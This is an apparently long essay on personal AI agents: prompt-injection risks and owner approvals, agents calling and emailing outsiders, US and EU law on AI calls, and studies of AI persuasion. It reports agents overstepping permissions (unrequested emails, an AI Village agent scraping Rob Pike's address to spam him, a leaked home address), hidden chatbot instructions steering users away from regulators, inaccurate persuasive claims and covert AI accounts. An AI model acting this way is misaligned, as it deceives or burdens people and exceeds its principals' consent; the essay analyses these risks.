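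A clever attacker would look for cases where the assistant's permission is unclear. Suppose the woman has told her dot to send the dentist's office whatever it needs. An email in the practice's name then asks for her insurance number and a copy of her passport. The dot should probably send the insurance number but not the passport, but her instructions don't make this clear. Asking her a short question would help more here than having a better reviewer.

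Reviewers also block legitimate work. If a reviewer wrongly stopped 1% of actions and a dot took 50 actions a day, the owner would have a task interrupted every other day. OpenAI also ran the reviewer on 5,000 unedited requests from employees' dots to see how often it refused them.

### Asking the owner

Asking for confirmation is the last chance to stop an attack. Dots follow a written policy on when to pause for approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested its general confirmation policy in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut the share of tasks with unintended results from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because there were already few unintended results to prevent.

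Asking the owner for approval also protects her only if she reads what she approves. If a dot asks her 20 questions a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attack, she'll see a hostile one about every 500 days. By then she has probably learned to press "allow" without thinking. Google says Gemini shouldn't interrupt people during routine research, which is sensible because needless questions encourage this habit as well as being inconvenient.

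A flaw in Muse that became public in September 2026 depended on such a mistake. An attacker could have reached a user's emails and files only if the user asked Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then pressed "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta responded by making the warning clearer. Standing permissions are riskier because the owner never sees the later requests. One Muse user chose "allow always" by mistake, and his agent sent his home address to everyone who made an offer on something he was selling (Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*).

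Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling a dot never to send an email until its owner has approved the exact wording and recipients. That would stop the garden centre's newsletter from getting her appointments, if the dot follows the rule and she reads the draft. Ordinary software should fill in the recipient and text on the approval screen, because a model fooled by an attacker might misdescribe the email. But she would have to approve every reply, including the one that moves her dentist's appointment to Friday.

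## Messages and calls to people who never signed up

Approving a draft protects a dot's owner from sending something she didn't mean, but the dentist's receptionist who receives the email has no say in that approval. The receptionist never accepted OpenAI's terms and may not know that an AI wrote the email if it comes from the owner's own address.

People can come into contact with somebody else's AI agent in three ways. It may write to them or call them, as an AI receptionist does. It may join a group chat they belong to, such as one for the parents in a school class. Or a user may let it read messages they sent the user long ago, such as a sister's texts about her divorce.

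| The outsider's position | Who agreed | Who tells the outsider | How the outsider can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent contacts them | The user | The agent, if its provider makes it do so | Hang up, block the sender or ask for no more contact |
| The agent joins their group chat | The member who added it | The app, which shows a new member | Leave, or have the agent removed |
| The agent reads their old messages | The person who received them | Nobody, unless that person does | Ask that person to stop |

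The receptionist can at least put the phone down. The sister can't object to something she doesn't know about.

### Muse's calls to businesses

Meta's employees began testing Muse's phone calls in August 2026, and some users got the feature in September. A user describes an errand, and Muse finds the business and its number, chooses which of the user's details to share, dials, works through the menus and waits on hold, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. Many businesses hang up on Muse because they are tired of spam calls and bots.

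One Meta employee had this problem with his insurance company, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. To address it, Meta gave half its employees a version of Muse in mid-September that could pass calls to human contractors in call centres. Employees who didn't want this had to join an opt-out group.

*Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports several problems with the test. In one case, found in internal posts, a tester shared information on the assumption that only an AI would handle it, then learned after the call that a human had made it. Meta told staff that the contractors who made the calls had been through a lot of training to keep data safe, and an employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Another employee asked Muse to negotiate his cable bill, and the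 transcript showed that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call.

A Meta vice-president then wrote that starting the test without proper disclosures "was a miss" and that the company had withdrawn the feature for now. Meta's spokesperson called employees' response "overwhelmingly positive" and promised to release human calling only with proper disclosures.

The vice-president also wrote that in some tests human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She didn't give the AI's rate, so the size of the gap is unknown. It is also unclear how much of the gap came from skill. A clerk who hangs up on machines will stay on the line for a person, so a less capable caller could succeed more often just by being human.

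That gives every provider a reason to make its agent sound human and to avoid disclosing that it is an AI. Meta opened calling to all paying US subscribers on 12 November. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports that in a recreated call to a Volvo dealership, shared by a Meta employee, Muse said whom it was calling for and that it was transcribing, but did not explicitly identify itself as an AI. One call can't show what Muse usually does, but a clerk can hardly decide whether to talk to an AI if she doesn't know she is talking to one.

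Businesses have a good reason not to hang up on every AI caller. A deaf person or someone with a severe stammer may use an agent because phoning is hard, and a business that refuses all AI callers also refuses that customer. This doesn't justify hiding the fact that the caller is an AI.

### Permission for one message or for all of them

A user can read a single message to one person before approving it, but standing permission covers every later message of the same kind, including messages to people the user hasn't met yet.

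Muse gave the YouTuber Matt Robb's address to everyone who made him an offer on Facebook Marketplace. It had written a standard reply that included the address for pickup, and Robb expected it to check with him before sending the reply. He first complained publicly that Muse had shared the address without permission. After a Meta executive got involved, he realized that he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", according to Engadget.

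If 20 people had made offers and Robb had to give approval each time, he would have had 20 chances to notice his address. He gave standing permission instead, so he had only one chance, before he knew who the buyers were.

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported in August 2026 that the AI assistant Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). The email was harmless, but she no longer trusted the assistant and disconnected her inbox. This prevented further emails, but as Al Bayan pointed out, the first had already reached someone else. Instinct's operator later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

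Connecting an inbox gives an agent the ability to send mail, but Stanton evidently didn't regard that as permission to send it, and most people probably wouldn't either. The recipient would also have reasonably assumed that she had written the email, or at least read it.

Nobody can carefully approve dozens of messages a day, so some standing permissions are unavoidable, but they can be much narrower than "always". Robb could have allowed Muse to give his address only to a buyer whose offer he had accepted, and only until the sale was finished. Emails could also end with a note that an agent sent them without review.

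### The AI Village emails

Telling recipients that a message comes from an AI doesn't make them want it. The nonprofit Sage runs an experiment called AI Village, in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and to count only acts that the recipient confirmed appreciating.

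AI agents thanked hundreds of programmers and teachers for their work, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The acts of kindness they counted were mostly emails they had sent. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply. An AI model wrote AI Digest's summary, so the figures may be slightly off.

One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the project's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals an email address that the programmer's profile may hide. About six minutes later, it had sent him six paragraphs of thanks. The email identified the model as its author and included a notice that the reader was interacting with an AI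 system. Pike was furious and replied publicly with obscenities.

Two other well-known programmers complained directly to the agents. Dan Abramov told them that spamming people wasn't kindness, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote only "Stop." The organisers then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first.

AI Village's creators could have anticipated the Christmas emails. A few weeks earlier, four of the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained factual errors, and most went to addresses the agents had made up. Adam Binksmith, one of the creators, said he probably should have changed the instructions then, though he thought the Christmas emails had wasted very little time.

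One unwanted email takes seconds to delete, but Willison argues that a person should decide each time whether to take up a stranger's time. Willison (2026) repeated this objection after another experimental agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders, and sent the police paperwork that they had to return for revision. The suppliers and the police had to do extra work because of mistakes that a human check might have caught.

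Turning off the agents' email accounts might not have been enough, as Willison also noted, because an agent with a web browser can sign up for a new account. The provider therefore needs both an instruction and a technical limit on outgoing contact.

### Five million calls

The time that agents take from other people is

users × calls per user × minutes per call.

Suppose one million people, a tenth of Muse's users, each ask an agent to get quotes from five businesses. Each request is reasonable, but together they produce five million calls. At three minutes each, businesses spend 250,000 hours on the phone, which is a year's work for about 125 people. If staff cost $20 an hour, the calls cost businesses $5 million.

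A person who phones businesses for quotes spends her own time as well as theirs, and many people would stop after two calls. An agent removes that limit, much as it does for scammers. A user can ask for ten quotes instead of five with almost no extra effort, and the five additional businesses do most of the extra work.

The novelist Robin Sloan noticed a sharp rise in flattering, personalized promotional emails that seemed to come from people asking an AI to find 500 recipients and write to each one (Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*). Sloan considers them worse than ordinary mass mailings because the personal interest they express is fake.

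The calls won't be spread evenly, because agents that share a model and a search engine will tend to pick the same businesses. Five million calls to 500,000 businesses would average ten each, which is easy to handle. But if a fifth of the calls went to 1,000 popular businesses, each would receive 1,000 calls and spend 50 hours answering them.

A business gains from answering as long as

chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of the call.

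If a sale earns a business $50, a call costs it $1, and each user hires one of the five businesses her agent calls, then each business can expect to earn $10 per call before the cost of the call. Under30CEO's *AI Phone Calls Go Mainstream as Meta Muse Dials Businesses* (2026) makes a similar case for staying on the line, since an agent booking a $200 appointment represents a paying customer. But if agents call 50 businesses for every job, the expected earnings fall to $1, which only just covers the call. If they call more than 50, it makes sense for businesses to hang up, even though some of those calls would have led to a booking.

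Providers could prevent many unwanted calls. If 1,000 users want to know whether a shop has a certain game console, the provider can call once and give them all the answer. A daily limit on calls to each business would also help, as it does against harassers. A provider could keep one list of businesses that don't want calls. If a salon asks one agent to stop calling, all of that provider's agents should stop. Businesses can help by putting booking links on their websites, so that agents have less reason to call.

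### Group chats

When an Instinct user adds the assistant to a group chat, the other members can try it before deciding whether to ask for an invitation. This is a clever way to attract users, but it lets one member bring an AI company into the whole group's conversation.

Suppose a mother adds her AI assistant to the class parents' chat to keep track of school events. The other parents can see that it has joined, but not what it stores or who can read that data. In a WhatsApp group, only an administrator can remove it, so a father who objects may have to persuade one to do so. He can leave the chat, but then he misses the news about school events.

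According to Al Bayan, Instinct's privacy policy of 17 November lets the company use some information to improve its models, but not information it takes directly from Google Workspace. Users can opt out of future use. It is unclear what a parent without an Instinct account could do about his own messages.

An assistant can also leak its owner's information to the group. If another parent asks when the owner will be away, the assistant might answer from her calendar. An assistant in a group should use only what people have said there unless its owner approves more. OpenAI avoids the problem by keeping dots in one-to-one text threads.

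Asking every member first would be fairest, but it would keep assistants out of most large groups. If each of 25 parents independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 0.9^25, or about 7%. A more practical rule would let the assistant read only messages that tag it, so people who object can choose not to tag it. The platform would have to enforce this, since the other members can't check what the assistant reads.

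### ChatGPT and old text messages

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and summarize the conversations in a Mac's Messages app, and draft and send replies. The Mac's owner has to install it and grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the other people in those conversations get no notice.

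OpenAI has set some limits on the plugin. ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for it, and the plugin doesn't upload or index the whole message history. The ChatGPT conversation stays on the Mac by default. If the user chooses to store it in the cloud, any messages it quotes are stored there too and may inform ChatGPT's memories. Even when the conversation stays on the Mac, OpenAI processes it to answer the request, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*.

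Paul Walsh, a security expert, compared the plugin to spyware. Apple's encryption still works, but a copy on another company's servers could give hackers or the police a "side door" to messages that Apple can't read. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" went a little too far, because the feature is off by default and the user has to allow it. That permission answers the objection for the user, but not for the sister, who was never asked whether her texts about her divorce could be made searchable.

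The foundation's Martin Shelton points out that people have always had to trust whoever they write to, since the recipient can take a screenshot. But a screenshot takes effort and usually captures a few selected messages, while a request to find everything the sister ever wrote about money takes seconds and can cover ten years.

The risk also grows with the number of people in a conversation. If 5% of people let an AI read their messages, and they decide independently, a message to one friend has a 5% chance of being read by an AI, and a message to 20 people has a 64% chance.

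Even a computer's owner may not know that an AI app can read their messages. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse's Mac app could read his texts although he thought he had refused permission. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to syncing messages. Aten answered that if he had opted in without knowing it, the design was still seriously flawed. He has a point, because his contacts were relying on him to understand what he had clicked.

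Withdrawing access may not remove the copies either. Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 one morning and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. According to the assistant's explanation, it had kept earlier messages so it could search them. Under the November policy, Instinct stops keeping data that came directly from Google Workspace when a user disconnects Workspace, unless the law requires otherwise. Data from other services may stay until the user separately asks for its deletion, and the people who wrote those messages would have to rely on the user to ask.

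### US law on AI calls

The main American law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). It requires callers to get the recipient's consent before making a robocall, meaning a call or text from an automatic dialling system or a call with an artificial or prerecorded voice. On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the TCPA (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024). Sales robocalls need written consent. People can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

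How far the consent rule applies to personal agents depends on the kind of phone line they call. According to the FCC's summary in a September 2026 draft order, the rule covers home lines, mobile numbers and a few other kinds. Muse can therefore probably call the dentist's landline without consent. A plumber who works from a mobile phone may be protected, unless a court decides that advertising the number amounts to consent. An agent can't easily tell which kind of line it is about to call.

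The law also requires artificial-voice messages to identify whoever is responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*. This rule doesn't require the caller to disclose that it is an AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring that disclosure at the start of a call, with protections for people who use AI because of a disability (FedScoop's *New FCC rules would require AI disclosures from robocallers*). The proposal was still unsettled in 2026, according to CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules* (2026), a guide from a company that sells voice agents. It is a good proposal, and it could protect disabled callers by requiring businesses to take their AI calls, without letting anyone hide the AI.

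New rules on opting out of calls and texts took effect on 25 November 2026. Callers can now require people to opt out through one method, such as replying "stop" or using a website, if they clearly explain it in each call or text. Opting out of one kind of informational message no longer stops the other kinds, though opting out of one advert still stops all advertising from that caller, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026). The rules are written for a single company that contacts many people. If the law treats each user of an AI agent as a separate caller, a salon that tells one user's agent to stop may have no legal protection from the agents of a million other users.

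People have less legal protection from written messages. A federal court in California held that texts from a recruitment chatbot didn't use an "artificial voice", according to Manatt. The rules on automatic dialling can still cover texts, but since 2021 they have applied only to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. An agent texting a number its user chose doesn't do that. The federal law on spam email lets companies send commercial messages until the recipient opts out, and it wouldn't have covered AI Village's thank-you notes because they weren't commercial.

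The 2024 ruling may not last. Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, according to Mondaq's *Car Dealer Chauffeured Into TCPA Wrong Number Case*, so a judge could decide that Congress didn't intend the 1991 law to cover a voice agent in live conversation. In one pending case, a woman alleges that three law firms' AI kept pitching legal services to her after she had answered "no" several times. She is also suing under Texas law, according to National Law Review's *AI Robocalls, TCPA, and Texas Converge in Class Action*, and her state claims could survive even if the courts narrow the federal rule.

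### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law is clearer about disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The only general exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear and given by the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

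The duty to disclose also covers people who aren't users. If an agent phoned a receptionist in Lyon, she would have the same right as the agent's user to know that it is an AI. As voices become more natural, providers can rely less on the exception for obvious cases. The rule is harder to apply to an email that an agent drafts and its user reads and sends, because the recipient is arguably dealing with the user.

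Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement. A hidden mark could help a phone company or mail service label a message, but it wouldn't help a receptionist listening to a call.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told they're talking to an AI, but it doesn't require their consent to the call. Separate EU privacy rules require consent for automated marketing calls, but an agent's call to ask about a haircut isn't marketing, so that requirement doesn't apply.

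### Who is liable for a Grok Bot call

Grok Bot's terms make the user legally responsible for its calls, including compliance with laws on robocalls and recording, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). In Ohio, one party to a call can usually record it without telling the other, while California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree. Grok Bot transcribes its calls live, so a user in Ohio whose bot calls a company's office in California could break the law without knowing it, though it is unsettled whether a live transcript counts as a recording.

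The terms are a contract between SpaceXAI and its customer, so they don't stop a plumber from suing SpaceXAI. The TCPA applies to whoever "initiates" a call, meaning whoever takes the steps needed to physically place it, as Mondaq's *SOLICITATION REQUIRES A SALE* (2026) explains. The user asks for the call, but SpaceXAI's system dials it from a temporary number that the company supplies. A court could reasonably decide that SpaceXAI initiated the call, or that SpaceXAI and the user both did. If SpaceXAI lost, it might try to recover the money from its customer under the terms.

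It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. SpaceXAI decides whether the bot identifies itself, whether it warns people about the transcript, and whether it calls the same plumber 40 times in a day for different users, so it should be responsible for those choices. The user should be responsible for what she asked the bot to do, such as calling a former partner who had told her not to.

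## Influence on beliefs and emotional attachment

People can hang up on an unwanted call from an AI, but they find it much harder to notice an assistant influencing their opinions, especially one they chose and enjoy talking to.

People can use AI to persuade others deliberately, as when a campaign has an AI text voters. An assistant can also shift opinions without anyone intending it, if its answers lean one way on a subject that millions of people ask about. People who have grown attached to an assistant may follow advice from it that they would question on a website. Researchers know most about deliberate persuasion because it is the easiest to test.

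### Experiments on deliberate persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. Averaged across versions of the experiment, opinion moved about 9 points further than in a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and at least 36% of the effect remained a month later.

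Lin and colleagues tested the same thing in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the model moved people 2 to 3 points towards its candidate on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of that shift remained a month later. It puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. The model was more persuasive with people who opposed its candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

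The supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compares people who talked to AI models supporting opposing candidates. Support for a candidate differed between the two groups by about 2 to 3 percentage points in the US, and by 6 to 10 points in Canada and Poland, where fewer voters may have had fixed views of the candidates.

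*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could persuade as well as AI, using 18,978 text conversations in which participants weren't told whether their partner was a person.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
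| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual debater did better than the AI's average.

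The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. It is still surprising that one 14-minute conversation had any effect on opinions months later, and this makes it unlikely that participants were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

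### What made the models persuasive

The models that made the most factual claims were usually the most persuasive. The *Science* experiment tested eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy, telling the model to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

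Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of one version of GPT-4o. People who want to persuade voters therefore don't need access to the largest models.

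Model size mattered less. Ten times as much computing in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, which is fairly reassuring evidence against the common worry that an assistant could use its memory to find each person's weak spot. But the models had only a participant's opinions and basic facts such as age and party, whereas a personal agent may have read ten years of its owner's email.

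Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

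Participants in the contest with the debaters were poor at detecting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant thought their partner had made things up. In the election study, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the truth.

Speed explains much of the AI's lead over people. The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

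That result matters for AI on messaging channels, because people normally text in short messages with pauses between them. An AI that texts this way may be only as persuasive as a champion debater. That is still a concern, because there are few champion debaters and the AI can talk to a million people at once. Nobody knows how well the results apply to phone calls, as all these experiments used text.

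### From percentage points to votes

A rough estimate of the effect on an election is

votes changed = users × share who discuss the vote × change in vote choice.

If an assistant has 10 million users, 2% of them discuss the vote with it, and it changes the choice of 3% of that group, it changes 6,000 votes. Each of these numbers could be badly wrong. The table adds more realistic assumptions one at a time.

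| Assumption added | Votes changed |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 |
| The change is 2.1 percentage points | about 4,300 |
| A third of the change lasts until the election, a month later | about 1,400 |
| 65% of these people vote | about 920 |
| 55% of conversations favour one candidate and 45% the other | about 90 |

An estimate of a 3-point change is too high for the US because it comes from comparing people who talked to opposing models. Intentions to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and intentions to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump model. The results from Canada and Poland would give a higher estimate.

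How much fading to assume depends on when people talk to the assistant. The effect of a conversation the night before the election has little time to fade, while a conversation ten months earlier might keep about 15% of its effect. Repeated conversations could maintain or increase the effect, but researchers haven't tested this properly.

Of the factors in the table, rival messages make the biggest difference. If an assistant pushes some people to the political left and almost as many to the right, most of the changes cancel out. Adverts, friends and news reports also compete with what the assistant says.

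Self-selection is harder to quantify. The participants were paid to talk about politics and, in the election study, knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside an experiment, people choose whether to discuss an election with an AI. Many who do will already have decided how to vote, which would reduce the effect. Others will ask because they're unsure, and they may be easier to persuade than the average participant.

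People also don't always do what they say they will. Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, but nobody can check their ballots. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made participants 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. For example, the fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures.

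The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. A campaign could therefore gain more from getting its own supporters to vote than from converting opponents. The US election study found some sign of this, as talking to a model that backed their candidate raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points. The estimate of 6,000 votes doesn't include this effect.

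Ninety votes spread over a whole country would almost never matter, but the estimate is that low only because the conversations shift votes in both directions. If the assistant leaned the same way in all of them, 920 votes would change. For a service with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same assumptions give about 110,000 votes, although these would be spread over many countries' elections.

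### The same slant in every conversation

A chatbot can favor a political candidate without its provider intending it. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with three ordinary chatbots. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The models probably picked up their preference in training, and because users share the same models, it reaches everyone who asks about the candidates.

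A provider can also deliberately shape answers through instructions that users never see. In October 2026, the privacy company Redact checked 545 WhatsApp help pages and found 102 hidden blocks of text in the code of 80 of them, according to Clubic's *WhatsApp masquait dans ses pages d'aide des instructions*. The blocks were instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot, which is separate from the Meta AI assistant. Most were ordinary, such as how to explain a term or which page to link to.

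Two of the blocks were more worrying. On a page about deleting an account, the chatbot's instructions told it not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or regulator. On a page about reporting and blocking people, they told it not to quote or interpret WhatsApp's terms of service or privacy policy if a user mentioned lawyers or legal action. They also told it not to refer to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the user brought them up first.

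WhatsApp's spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, blamed a technical error for making the text visible. He said the company wanted its support chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp rather than legal advice, according to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026). WhatsApp removed the text from the pages after Wired asked about it.

A chatbot can tell someone that a regulator exists without giving legal advice. It is reasonable to stop it from giving legal advice, because it could easily get the law wrong. But WhatsApp's own European privacy policy has a paragraph on users' right under the GDPR to complain to the Irish data protection authority, and the chatbot could have linked to it without interpreting anything.

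The reports don't show how many people asked about complaints or what the chatbot told them, so it is unclear how much harm the instructions did. They do show that a company can steer a very large number of conversations with little effort. A human support worker given the same rule might have told a journalist, but the chatbot's users couldn't find out that the company had instructed it to avoid the subject. Removing the text from the help pages hides the instructions again, whether or not WhatsApp has changed them.

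A model's answers can be slanted even when nobody has instructed it to slant them. In July 2025, Simon Willison and others found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that when asked for its opinion, the model had reasoned that it should look for the views of its company or its owner.

### Asking Grok what is true

This is a particular concern because many people on X use Grok to check facts, tagging it in a reply to a post and asking whether the post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots on X, and most were about politics, the economy and current events.

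For a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdict matched that of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. The fact-checkers themselves agreed with each other only 64% of the time, because people tend to ask about disputed claims. When both bots judged the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often when the researchers used a version of it directly, outside X, so the version on X could probably be improved.

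Grok can also contradict itself. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users asked it about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok sometimes both confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by AI bots changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks usually do. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok.

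Grok answers fact-checking requests in minutes and covers posts that no professional would have time to check. Like Perplexity, it rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which is some evidence that its verdicts don't simply reflect its owner's politics. But one edit to Grok's system prompt could change its verdicts overnight. X could regularly publish a comparison of Grok's verdicts with those of several independent fact-checkers, which would make a sudden change visible.

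### Malicious AI swarms

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns about large groups of AI-run accounts that pretend to be people, unlike Grok, which posts under its own name. Each account would have its own personality and memory, join a community and behave normally for months. The accounts would then promote the same idea in different words, see which versions got the best response and adjust.

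People partly judge what is reasonable by what others seem to believe. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular, or make its opponents think they were alone, without persuading anyone through argument. Older bot networks could be detected because they posted identical text at the same moment, but a swarm could vary both its wording and its timing. Its posts could also end up in the training data of later models. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated behaviour. They also want better ways for people to prove they are human while staying anonymous, and an independent observatory that shares evidence of such campaigns.

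Sceptics reply that false or misleading posts have always been plentiful. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that most people see little misinformation because they aren't looking for it, and those who do look already have plenty. They concluded that making more of it, or making it more convincing, would change little. They also doubted that personalizing messages would have much effect, and the small benefit of tailoring in the *Science* experiment supports that doubt.

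The cost of people's attention also supports them. In the contest with the debaters, participants earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80 in pay. If 2 in 100 people changed their vote after one, each changed vote would cost about £140 in pay, and running the AI would add very little. Campaigns can't normally pay voters to listen, and few people will volunteer to debate immigration policy with a stranger for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves expect that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that platforms' account checks will limit whom an AI can reach.

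This reply works well against the idea that AI accounts will argue millions of people into new opinions. It is weaker against false consensus, because 20 similar comments can influence someone who scrolls past without paying much attention to any of them. One real-world test suggests AI accounts can at least go unnoticed. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They reported in a draft that the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. Moderators and users were outraged that nobody had asked for their consent, and the researchers didn't publish the study. Those users had asked for counterarguments, so the success rate is weak evidence of how persuasive AI accounts would be elsewhere.

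There doesn't seem to be good evidence yet that an AI swarm has changed an election. This is only slightly reassuring, because a successful swarm would be hard to detect, but it is a reason to fund detection before restricting what ordinary people can post.

### What people come to feel about an assistant

The persuasion experiments paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from someone the reader already knows can be unusually effective. The experiments may therefore understate the influence of an assistant that texts a person every day for a year, since it is no longer much like a stranger to them.

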